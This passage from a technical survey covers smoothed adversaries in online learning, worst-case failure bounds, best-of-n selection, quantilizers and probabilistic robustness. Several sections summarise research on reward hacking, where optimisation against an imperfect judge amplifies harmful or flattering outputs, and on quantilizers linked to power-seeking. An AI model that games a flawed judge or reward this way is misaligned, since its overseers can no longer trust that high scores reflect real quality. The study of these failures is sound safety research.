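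The efficient learner's regret now depends on 1/σ itself instead of its logarithm. With d = 10 and σ = 0.01, the best possible learner needs about 4,600 rounds to bring its average regret per round down to 0.1, and the efficient one needs about 100,000, ignoring constant and other logarithmic factors. With σ = 10^-6, they need about 14,000 and one billion. For noise in 100 coordinates, as in the earlier example, the efficient learner's bound gives no useful guarantee before about 10^162 rounds.

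Block and colleagues proved that part of this loss is unavoidable for learners that must commit to a rule before they see the input. If such a learner's total running time is less than about 1/√σ, it cannot guarantee a regret below T/200 for every class of up to 1/σ rules. This is because when the base is uniform on 1/σ points, every distribution on those points is σ-smooth, so the adversary is unrestricted. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren had already shown in 2016 that an oracle does not make learning fast against such an adversary.

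This lower bound is about arbitrary classes, but a particular class may have structure that an algorithm can exploit. In 2022, Block and Max Simchowitz published an efficient, nearly optimal learner for generalised linear functions. Block and colleagues also left open how well efficient learners can do if they see the input before choosing a rule.

### When the learner does not know the base distribution

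A learner needs the base distribution to construct the cover in advance and to generate the noise in the efficient method, but in many applications this distribution is unknown. With independent data this is not a problem, because empirical risk minimisation works without any model of the data's distribution.

Block and colleagues use bisection to show what can go wrong when the learner doesn't know the base distribution. Before the game starts, the adversary tosses a coin for each of T labels. These labels determine every input, because each input is the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie given the earlier labels. Let the base distribution be uniform on these T points. Each point has base probability 1/T, so the adversary is σ-smooth for σ = 1/T even though it chooses every input exactly. A learner that doesn't know the points can only guess, and over 100 rounds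 it makes 50 mistakes on average. A threshold can label the 100 points in only 101 ways, so a learner that knew the points could always predict the label given by most of the ways still possible. Each mistake would rule out at least half of the remaining ways, so the learner would make at most six mistakes.

Smoothness still limits how often the adversary can surprise the learner. If the base distribution consists of 100 equally likely cells, the input can come from a cell new to the learner in at most 100 rounds. Researchers have turned this observation into "surprise lemmas", which bound how often a function can be large on the next input when it was small on all the earlier ones.

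In 2024 Block, Rakhlin and Abhishek Shetty used such a lemma to show that empirical risk minimisation succeeds with an unknown base if some rule in the class generates the labels. In 2025 Moïse Blanchard removed this condition with an algorithm called R-Cover, which builds its covers from the inputs seen so far. Its regret is of order √(dT/σ), and Blanchard proved that in general no algorithm can do much better.

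Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, obtained a similar result for learners that predict numbers and are scored by squared error. Over a long enough run, the regret is of order √((1/σ − 1)dT), up to logarithmic factors, where d is a version of the VC dimension for numerical predictions. They proved a matching lower bound for linear predictors with at least two variables. The regret of these predictors grows like log T when σ = 1 but like √T for any fixed σ below 1, so even a slight freedom to choose distributions changes the rate.

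The algorithm combines many experts. Each expert uses the first function on a fixed list that agrees with all its earlier predictions, except in certain rounds where its instructions fix the value it predicts. With enough of these corrections an expert can imitate any function in the class, and smoothness ensures that a small number is enough. Hedge then gives more weight to experts with few corrections. For 100 rounds there are 201^100 experts, or about 10^230, so the algorithm only shows what is possible without limits on computation.

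An efficient algorithm followed in October 2026, in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* by Voitovych, Block and colleagues. Labels are +1 or −1. Before each prediction, the algorithm adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each past label, then calls the oracle once to find the rule that best fits the noisy labels. It doesn't need to know the base distribution, σ or T.

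The example with a single input shows why noise of this size is enough. After 1,000 rounds, the random numbers add up to about 32 in either direction, so the adversary can't predict which rule the oracle will return unless one rule leads by at least roughly that much. For general classes, the proof compares the algorithm with an imaginary learner that runs a version of Hedge on a cover for the true base distribution. The two learners make similar predictions on past inputs, and a surprise lemma extends this to the next input.

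Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order d√(T/σ), which is √d times the optimum. Voitovych and colleagues first proved a weaker bound, growing like T^(3/4), for a different algorithm. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then proposed the Gaussian method, and the researchers completed the proof with the model.

The table compares the bounds for binary labels over a million rounds with d = 10. It leaves out constant factors and, in the last three rows, logarithmic factors.

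| Base distribution | Computation | Regret bound | σ = 0.01 | σ = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | unlimited | √(dT ln(T/(dσ))) | 12,700 | 15,900 |
| known | efficient | √(dT/σ) | 31,600 | above 1 million |
| unknown | unlimited | √(dT/σ) | 31,600 | above 1 million |
| unknown | efficient | d√(T/σ) | 100,000 | above 1 million |

No learner can make more than a million mistakes in a million rounds, so a bound above that is useless here. If the learner must be efficient or does not know the base distribution, 1/σ replaces ln(1/σ) in the bound. When both conditions hold, the bound grows only by a further factor of √d. The omitted logarithms can matter, because the theorem behind the last row includes a factor of about 365 for σ = 0.01, and a million rounds are then too few for it to guarantee anything.

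### Predicting probabilities

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is predicting a probability instead of a label. The usual way to score such predictions is the logarithmic loss, which is −ln p if the forecaster gave probability p to what actually happened. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and infinite for a probability of zero. The proofs for binary labels and squared error don't apply to the logarithmic loss because they rely on the loss in each round being bounded.

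*Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, November 2026) solved this problem for labels that follow some unknown rule in the class. Its algorithms mix a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. With two labels and a mixing parameter of 0.01, no label gets a probability below about 0.005. The loss in one round is then at most 5.3, and the mixing adds at most 0.01 to the loss per round.

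Against an adaptive adversary, the learner divides the rounds into blocks. At the start of each block, it builds a cover from the inputs seen so far, then runs Hedge on this cover until the block ends. A simpler method works if the adversary's distributions may depend on earlier inputs but not on labels or predictions. In each round, the learner picks the rule in its current cover that gives the past labels the highest probability. This cover has to match each rule only on average over the past inputs, instead of on every one of them as in the first method.

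For classes whose covers grow like (1/ε)^d, the regret is of order √(dT/σ), compared with order d for independent inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases. For a million rounds, d = 10 and σ = 0.01, the first is about 31,600 and the second about 10, even though the adversary does not tamper with the labels in either case. A lower bound by Liu and Roy shows that their results are essentially the best possible for some natural classes. Earlier work achieved faster rates with a known base distribution, so not knowing it makes the rate slower here too.

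### How far the limit on the adversary can be relaxed

σ-smoothness limits the density ratio at every point, which excludes some harmless adversaries. Suppose the base is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary moves the mean to 1. The ratio of the new density to the old one at x is e^(x − 1/2). This is only about 12 at x = 3, but it grows without bound as x increases, so the shifted distribution isn't σ-smooth for any σ.

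A natural alternative is to limit an average of the ratio instead of its maximum. An f-divergence is the average, over the base distribution, of some convex function f of the density ratio. If f is essentially the square, the limit says that the average of r² is at most some number M. For the shifted bell curve, this average is e, or about 2.72. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an event with base probability q then has probability at most √(Mq) under the adversary's distribution. An event with base probability 10^-6 could therefore rise to 0.0016, compared with 10^-4 for a σ-smooth adversary with σ = 0.01. (Applied to the event that a fixed system fails, the same inequalities turn an average failure rate into a guarantee.)

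Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, determined how far one can go in this direction. They call a set of distributions generalized smooth if, for some base distribution and some function ρ, every distribution P in the set satisfies

P(A) ≤ ρ(base probability of A)

for all events A, where ρ(q) tends to 0 as q does. The σ-smooth adversary corresponds to ρ(q) = q/σ, and the limit on the average of r² to ρ(q) = √(Mq). Their theorem states that every class with finite VC dimension is learnable against an adversary restricted to a given set of distributions if and only if that set is generalized smooth.

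The condition is necessary because the adversary can otherwise use bisection. If the condition fails, then for some ε > 0 there are infinitely many separate regions, each of which the adversary can hit with probability at least ε. We can number these regions with the fractions between 0 and 1. The rules that label a region by whether its number is above or below a threshold then form a class of VC dimension 1. The adversary can bisect the numbers as it would the interval, and it succeeds in at least a fraction ε of the rounds, so the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T.

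The theorem is about when all such classes can be learned. A class with finite Littlestone dimension is learnable against any adversary, even when the theorem's condition fails. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that the same condition determines when all classes of finite VC dimension allow differentially private learning, in which no single record can influence the result much.

How much the weaker condition raises the regret depends on whether the learner is told which distributions the adversary may use. If it is, the regret depends on the logarithm of the number of separate regions that the adversary could hit with probability at least ε. When the average of r² is at most M, there are at most M/ε² such regions, because each must have base probability at least ε²/M. The regret is then still of order √(dT ln T) for a fixed M. For learners without this information, Blanchard and colleagues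 prove bounds against the same adversary that grow like T^(2/3) instead of √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Comparing the learner with a more cautious rule

In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025) change what the learner is compared with, instead of assuming a base distribution or restricting the adversary. A comparison rule counts as wrong on an input if it gives the wrong label to any point within distance γ of that input. The learner has to predict only the label of the actual input.

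If N balls of radius γ cover the space of inputs, the regret against the best rule under this stricter standard is at most √(Td ln(eN/d)). On [0, 1] with γ = 0.005, N is 100, so the bound for thresholds over a million rounds is about 2,400.

Bisection no longer defeats the learner, because after seven rounds every threshold that fits the labels is within 0.005 of the next input. Whichever label the adversary declares, each of these thresholds mislabels some point near that input, so it counts as wrong along with the learner.

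Montasser and colleagues also consider a milder standard, under which a rule counts as wrong on an input only if it mislabels nearly half or more of the points that Gaussian noise produces around it. Under both standards, the bound depends on the inverse of the distance or noise level only through a logarithm, as it does on 1/σ when the base distribution is known. The guarantee is useful if some rule in the class labels most inputs correctly and few of them lie close to its boundary. If even the best rule has many inputs close to its boundary, the learner may make many mistakes and still have low regret.

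## How does a limit on the adversary turn an average failure rate into a guarantee?

A regret bound compares a learner with the best rule in some class, so it can hold even when both fail often. For a system that has finished training, people usually want to know something simpler: how often can an adversary make it fail? Suppose the system fails with probability p on an input drawn from the base distribution. A σ-smooth adversary, who can't give any event more than 1/σ times its base probability, then makes it fail with probability at most

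min(1, p/σ)

The inputs on which the system fails form an event with base probability p. The definition of σ-smoothness applies to every event, so the adversary can raise this probability to at most p/σ. With p = 10^-6 and σ = 0.01, each attempt succeeds with probability at most 1 in 10,000, even if the adversary knows exactly which inputs cause failures.

An adversary with that knowledge can also reach the bound, at least when the base distribution is continuous. If p is below σ, they multiply the density of every failing input by 1/σ and spread the remaining probability over other inputs. If p is at least σ, they choose only failing inputs.

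An average failure rate p is therefore useful only if it is well below σ. To keep failures below 1% when σ = 0.001, p must be at most 10^-5. If N independent tests produce no failures, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so establishing this bound at that confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

### Failures of different severity

Since some failures are worse than others, let L be the loss on an input, and let r be the adversary's density divided by the base density. The expected loss under the adversary's distribution is then the base average of r × L, where r lies between 0 and 1/σ and has a base average of 1. The adversary maximizes this by setting r to 1/σ on the inputs with the highest losses, which uses up all the adversary's probability once those inputs make up a fraction σ of the base distribution.

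The worst expected loss is therefore the mean loss over the worst σ fraction of the base distribution, which is called the conditional value at risk in finance. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes it both as the average of a tail and as the worst expectation when no outcome may become more than 1/σ times as likely. If the loss is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, the worst expected loss is min(1, p/σ).

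Suppose a system answers in 1 second on 99% of inputs, 10 seconds on 0.9% and 100 seconds on 0.1%. The mean delay is 1.18 seconds. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can raise it to the mean of the slowest 1%, which is 19 seconds. Dividing the overall mean by σ gives a valid but much weaker bound of 118 seconds.

There is also a formula that avoids sorting the losses, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) credits to Rockafellar and Uryasev. The conditional value at risk is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

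t + (1/σ) × E[ max(L − t, 0) ]

Every t gives a valid upper bound. Because r averages 1, the adversary's expected loss is t plus the average of r × (L − t), and r is at most 1/σ. In the example, t = 10 gives a bound of 10 + 100 × 0.001 × 90 = 19 seconds.

For m equally weighted test results and σ = n/m, the worst case is the average of the n largest losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) shows that the adversary can always reach this worst case with a uniform distribution on n of the m results. With 10,000 results and σ = 0.01, the estimate of the worst case depends mostly on 100 of them, so it is much less precise than the overall mean.

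### Many rounds

Suppose the adversary has T rounds and can adapt to what happened in earlier ones. Whatever happened before, each round fails with probability at most p/σ. By a union bound, which adds up the bounds for each round, the probability of at least one failure is at most Tp/σ. With p = 10^-6 and σ = 0.01, this bound is 10% for 1,000 rounds, but by 10,000 rounds it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

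A slightly better bound is 1 − (1 − p/σ)^T, because the system avoids failure in each round with probability at least 1 − p/σ. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is 63%. If the system changes between rounds, p must be at least the failure rate of every version.

Both bounds cover only failures that a single input can cause. If a failure takes a sequence of T inputs, the adversary can make that sequence up to 1/σ^T times as likely as it would be under independent draws. For ten inputs and σ = 0.01, this factor is 10^20. A low failure rate in random ten-message conversations would therefore guarantee almost nothing against an adversary who steers the conversation.

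### Searching for the worst input

One way to interpret σ is through the number of inputs an adversary can try. Suppose an adversary draws n inputs independently from the base distribution and picks the one that is worst for the system. The chosen input can belong to an event A only if at least one of the n draws does, and the probability of that is at most n times the base probability of A. The adversary is therefore 1/n-smooth, and the same is true for any rule for choosing among the draws.

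If they can recognise failures, they succeed whenever any of the draws is a failure, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 10^-6:

| Number of draws n | Bound, min(1, np) | Actual probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 99.995% |

Conversely, the coupling argument of Haghtalab and colleagues means that a person who picks from enough independent draws can imitate any σ-smooth adversary, with some probability δ of failing. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, put the required number of draws at about (1/σ) ln(1/δ). A σ-smooth adversary is therefore roughly as strong as someone who gets 1/σ random attempts and keeps the best one. Someone who takes a promising input and improves it step by step is not limited in this way.

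A widely used system faces a similar search even if nobody is trying to break it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day.

Language models also answer randomly, so the same query can cause a failure on one attempt and not on the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces some unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A model with an elicitation probability of 10^-6 on every query has the same average failure rate as a model that always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest. But if an adversary with σ = 0.001 chooses the query, the first model still fails with probability 10^-6, while the second fails with probability 10^-3.

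One therefore has to look at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, not only the average. Jones and colleagues use a small test to estimate how high these probabilities will be among a much larger number of queries, n. They convert each probability P to a score, −ln(−ln P), and assume that the highest scores rise linearly with ln n. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that users don't adapt to the model's answers.

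### Selection by an imperfect judge

The same calculation applies when an AI system chooses among its own outputs. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers, and the system returns the one that an automatic judge scores highest. The base distribution is the model's ordinary output. If the judge overrates a harmful kind of answer that the model writes once in a million answers, best-of-1,000 selection returns such an answer at most 0.1% of the time.

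Many researchers measure how far selection moves a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the density ratio averaged over the selected answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. A limit on this average is much weaker than a limit on the ratio itself, because a distribution with a divergence of at most 5.9 can give the one-in-a-million answer a probability of about 48%.

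Judges also make small errors on ordinary answers. Under a 1/n-smooth distribution, the average of r² is at most n, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the judge's average error on selected answers is at most √(n × mean squared error). If the typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.1 for n = 100 and 1 for n = 10,000. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a lower bound showing that the loss from best-of-n can grow at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. More selection can therefore make answers worse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where true quality rises and then falls as n grows.

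Training a model against a judge can change probabilities far more than selection does. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, assume that training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where β measures the optimisation pressure. In their simplest example, the judge scores good outputs 0 and mistakenly gives bad ones a higher score. Suppose bad outputs score 1 and have probability 10^-6 under the original model, so the judge is wrong about only one in a million of that model's outputs. Bad outputs then make up 2% of the trained model's outputs at β = 10 and 99.8% at β = 20.

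Dandapanthula and colleagues respond by changing which outputs they use to measure the judge's errors. They prove that the loss from training is at most β/2 × C × V. V is the variance of the judge's error on the outputs that experts check, and C is the largest ratio of a trained model's probability of producing an output to the probability that experts check it. To keep C small, they sample outputs for checking in proportion to the highest probability that training on any plausible judge could give each one. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs with a total probability of 10^-6, and optimisation is strong. About 1,500 expert labels then have a 95% chance of correcting the judge on all of them. If experts labelled ordinary outputs instead, 70 million labels would have a 95% chance of leaving at least a dozen uncorrected.

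This calculation assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's score in a certain average sense, and the researchers say one typically can't verify that assumption. But their experiments on clinical notes and flattery also found that checking outputs from the new distribution reduced the problem, while checking ordinary outputs did not.

### Quantilizers

An agent can also limit its own optimisation. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might describe what a person would do in the same situation. With q = 1 the agent imitates that person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

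A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so q corresponds to σ. If the utility function leaves out some cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of q = 0.01, where the expected cost is at most 100 times as high. A quantilizer also has the highest expected utility of any strategy within the same 1/q limit. The argument is the same as for conditional value at risk, with utility in place of loss.

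Suppose 90% of a person's possible actions score 1, 9% score 5 and 1% score 10, and their average hidden cost is 0.06:

| q | Mean score | Highest possible mean hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 60 | −50 |

The guarantee needs an upper limit on how much better an action can be than its score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calculates that if actions can be better by up to c, the guaranteed result falls by a further (1/q − 1)c. For q = 0.1 and c = 1, the reduction is 9, because the top 10% of actions could each be 9 worse than their scores while the other 90% are 1 better, and the hidden effects would still average zero. Without an upper limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are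 not, either imitation or full maximization gives the best guarantee.

The base distribution also has to make harmful actions rare. An agent that settles for a good enough result might still build a maximizer to get it. If the base distribution models a person who would build one with probability 10^-6, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so with probability at most 10^-4. A uniform distribution over all possible actions gives no such protection, because bizarre actions are as probable as ordinary ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision rules it links to power-seeking.

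According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One likely reason is that the limits on individual actions multiply. With q = 0.1, each action can be up to 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so a sequence of ten actions can be up to 10^10 times as likely. A limit that loose does little to prevent a plan that is harmful only as a whole.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (driving a car out of a valley, hopping and playing pinball), using recorded human play as the base distribution. In all three, a maximizer scored high on the stated objective but did badly on the real one, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. There,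 the quantilizers had to learn from the best few of just 380 recorded games, and the harm from having fewer examples may have outweighed the benefit of having better ones.

### Why added noise is a different limit

Adding noise to an input also restricts an adversary, and we can convert the noise level into a value of σ and use p/σ. This works well for a single number in [0, 1] and Gaussian noise with s = 0.1, because the noise has a density of at most 4, so σ is about 0.25. But, as in online learning, σ shrinks with every further coordinate. With 100 coordinates it is about 10^-60, which makes p/σ too large to be useful unless p is even smaller.

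The same problem arises with other shapes of noise. Block and Simchowitz (2022), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions*, note that uniform noise within a distance ε of a point in the d-dimensional unit ball gives σ = ε^d.

The best regret bounds for a known base distribution depend on σ only through ln(1/σ), so a tiny σ barely weakens them. The bound p/σ grows in proportion to 1/σ, so with 100 coordinates it is useless unless p is below 10^-60. Limiting the average of r² instead, a special case of the weaker condition that Block and Polyanskiy study, helps only a little. For this noise the average is about 10^45, so p would have to be far below 10^-45.

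A tighter inequality would not remove the problem. Suppose a system fails on every input within distance 1.2 of the centre of the 100-dimensional unit cube, and nowhere else. This ball fills only about 2 × 10^-32 of the cube, so no feasible number of random tests would find it. Noise with s = 0.1 moves a point by about 0.1 × √100 = 1. If an adversary picks the centre, the noisy input therefore stays inside the ball, and the system fails, with probability 99.7%.

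An adversary who chooses a bounded density is sometimes stronger than one who chooses a starting point to which noise is added. Suppose instead that the system fails whenever the first coordinate is within 5 × 10^-9 of a multiple of 0.01. These thin layers also have a small total volume, but they run through the whole cube. A σ-smooth adversary can concentrate on all of them, but noise spreads any starting point evenly across the layers and the gaps between them.

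| Where the system fails | Average failure rate p | Worst case, σ = 0.01 | Worst case, noise with s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the ball around the centre | 2 × 10^-32 | 2 × 10^-30 | at least 99.7% |
| In the thin layers | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | about 10^-6 |

Knowing the shape of the failure region can make noise useful again. Block and Simchowitz introduced directional smoothness, which limits the density along each direction instead of over the whole space. *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) emphasizes that Gaussian noise satisfies the same limit in any number of dimensions. If all failures lie between two parallel planes 0.001 apart, an input perturbed by Gaussian noise with s = 0.1 lands between them with probability at most 0.4%, wherever it started.

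Without such knowledge, one has to measure the local failure rate instead of p. The local failure rate at a point x is the probability that the system fails after noise has shifted x. It is easy to estimate for one chosen point: if the system is tested on 3,000 noisy copies of that point and never fails, the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But an adversary can choose x, so a guarantee requires a bound on the highest local failure rate over all points.

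The average failure rate p limits how common bad neighbourhoods are. Apart from effects at the edges of the cube, the local failure rates average to p, so if p is 10^-6, at most one point in a thousand can have a local failure rate above 0.1%. But an adversary needs only one such point. Random tests can easily miss these points, so ruling them all out takes a proof about the system.

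## Can a learned system be specified by how many nearby inputs make it fail?

A specification can limit the local failure rate, meaning how often noise around an input makes a system fail, for most inputs or for all of them. It can also rule out failures near an input altogether. The main options differ in who picks the input and who picks the perturbation, which is the small change to that input:

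| Specification | Input picked by | Perturbation picked by | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case guarantee | chance | chance | the overall failure rate is at most p |
| Probabilistic robustness | chance | chance | all but a fraction ε of inputs have a local failure rate of at most ρ |
| Smoothed guarantee | adversary | chance | every input has a local failure rate of at most ρ |
| Adversarial robustness | chance | adversary | all but a fraction ε of inputs have no failing perturbation |
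| Worst-case guarantee | adversary | adversary | no input has a failing perturbation |

Suppose the system reads road signs for a car, and the perturbations are camera noise. With an average-case guarantee, the manufacturer can predict how many readings in a million will be wrong, but the same few signs could cause all the errors. Under probabilistic robustness, the system misreads most signs no more than a fraction ρ of the time, but drivers don't know which signs are the exceptions. A smoothed guarantee covers every sign, so it holds even if a vandal picks the sign, as long as the noise is still random. Adversarial robustness protects most signs against any small change, including a deliberate one, and a worst-case guarantee extends that protection to all signs.

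Zhao (2025) argues in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that adversarial robustness matters mainly for security, while limits on failure rates suit systems that nobody is attacking. Safety engineers already set such limits, for example on how often an emergency shutdown system may fail when needed.

A smoothed guarantee and adversarial robustness can rank systems in opposite ways. Suppose system A fails on 1% of the perturbations of every input, while system B fails on all perturbations of 1% of inputs and nowhere else:

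| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Inputs with a local failure rate above 2% | none | 1% |
| Highest local failure rate | 1% | 100% |
| Inputs with at least one failing perturbation | 100% | 1% |

An adversary who picks the input does far more damage to B, and one who picks the perturbation does far more damage to A.

Probabilistic robustness is closer to an average-case guarantee. If the overall failure rate is p, at most a fraction p/ρ of inputs have a local failure rate above ρ. Conversely, if at most a fraction ε of inputs have a local failure rate above ρ, the overall failure rate is below ε + ρ.

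A smoothed guarantee is harder to state for a classifier than for the simplex method. Adding noise to a linear program gives a new linear program with its own running time, but a slightly noisy picture of a cat should still be classified as a cat. If the correct label changes anywhere in a continuous space of inputs, some almost identical inputs have different correct labels. Adding Gaussian noise to two such inputs gives nearly the same distribution of noisy inputs, so the classifier gives nearly the same mix of answers for both. If an input's failure rate is the share of its noisy versions that don't receive its correct label, the two failure rates add up to at least about 100%, and at least one must be about 50% or more. A low failure rate can therefore be guaranteed only for inputs some distance from any change of label.

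Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, describe a similar goal. Their "lazy adversary" chooses a set of perturbations and a probability for each, then draws one at random for every input. The learner should keep the failure probability small for every input the data distribution can produce. They then analyse criteria that average over the inputs instead.

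### How noise misses nearby errors

Even for a linear classifier, resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to an adversary. Suppose inputs have 10,000 coordinates, a flat boundary separates the two labels, and one input lies at distance 1 from it. Gaussian noise with s = 0.2 moves this input by about 0.2 × √10,000 = 20. But only movement perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and in that direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. An error therefore requires a shift of five standard deviations, which has probability 3 × 10^-7. An adversary who knows the boundary can cause the error with a perturbation of length just over 1.

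Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied perturbations between these extremes. In their semi-random model, the adversary picks the best perturbation that combines m randomly chosen directions in a d-dimensional space. To fool a linear classifier, the perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary, because the direction straight to the boundary keeps only about √(m/d) of its length when projected onto the space spanned by the random directions.

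In the example, an adversary restricted to a single random direction typically needs a perturbation of length 100 or more to cause an error. With 25 directions the required length is about 20, the same as the length of the almost harmless noise. With 100 directions, which is 1% of the total, it is about 10, half the length of the noise.

Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar result for curved boundaries that are flat enough for a ball of radius at least about 5d/m times the input's distance from the boundary to fit against either side. For m = 100 directions out of d = 10,000, the radius must be at least about 500 times that distance. They couldn't measure the curvature of real networks' boundaries directly, but two-dimensional slices looked nearly flat except where several classes met. On four image classifiers, the average length of the perturbation needed to cross the boundary was between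 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, even when the adversary controlled only 1% of the dimensions.

### Training for most perturbations

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unperturbed examples. Adversarial training instead searches for the perturbation of each example that causes the highest loss, and trains the network on the perturbed example. This makes attacks harder but usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

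In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed a compromise in which a classifier counts as wrong on an input only if more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations cause an error. They cited smoothed analysis as a precedent, arguing that in both cases a few rare events account for most of the difficulty of the worst case.

For losses that vary in size, the ρ-essential supremum replaces the maximum. It is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. With 1,000 equally likely perturbations and ρ = 0.01, it is the eleventh-highest loss. With ρ = 0, it is the maximum, ignoring perturbations with probability zero.

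This quantity is hard to minimise, so Robey and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk. Here that is the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. Their training method repeats three steps:

1. Draw M random perturbations of each training example and calculate the losses.
2. Adjust a threshold for each example. Raise it if more than ρM of the losses are at or above it, and lower it if there are fewer.
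3. Change the network's weights to reduce the amounts by which losses exceed their thresholds. Perturbations with losses below the threshold have no effect.

Their theory explains why ignoring a few perturbations can help so much. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, if an adversary may choose any perturbation of length up to 20, an input must be at least 20 from the boundary to be safe. If the perturbation is instead drawn uniformly at random from the same ball, a distance of about 0.95 is enough to limit the chance of an error to one in a million, and about 0.47 is enough to limit it to one in a hundred.

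Robey and colleagues apply this to two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with different means. Suppose the classes are equally common, each mean is 2 standard deviations from the midpoint, and perturbations have length up to 1 standard deviation. The best linear classifier is wrong on 2.3% of unperturbed inputs. In any number of dimensions, at least one perturbation makes it fail on 15.9% of inputs. If an input counts as an error only when more than 1% of its perturbations fail (ρ = 0.01), the error rate is about 3.9% in 100 dimensions and 2.4% in 10,000. For any fixed ρ above 0, the extra error shrinks like 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows.

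Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Perturbations could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, and the attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the loss.

| Training method | Correct without perturbation | Correct under attack | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
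| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial, with DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method beat the best alternative by 5.65 percentage points on the last measure and lost little ordinary accuracy. Its lead was smaller on two sets of digit images, 1.8 points on SVHN and 0.2 on MNIST. It gave no protection against the attack on CIFAR-10, where almost every image still had a failing perturbation, as expected from the linear example.

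A year earlier, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had proposed a different compromise, based on the q-norm of the loss L over random perturbations:

(E[L^q])^(1/q)

The q-norm equals the average loss when q = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as q grows. If each error costs 1 and the local failure rate is 10^-6, the q-norm is 10^-6 for q = 1, 0.25 for q = 10 and 0.87 for q = 100. Large values of q therefore weight rare failures heavily. Robey and colleagues criticise q because it has no direct meaning for a user. ρ is easier to interpret because it specifies what fraction of perturbations may fail.

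The q-norm is also hard to estimate for large q, because ordinary random samples miss the rare perturbations that dominate it. Rice and colleagues instead draw a sequence of perturbations that increasingly favours high losses, and take the geometric mean of the losses. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and q = 1,000, this gave an estimate of 4.99, compared with 1.22 from simple random sampling. An attack found a perturbation with a loss of 18.1.

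The measurements also show that the choice of q can change which network looks better. The ordinary network had a lower average loss than an adversarially trained one (0.45 against 0.73), but was already worse at q = 10 (0.84 against 0.73).

### Whether probabilistic robustness is easier to learn

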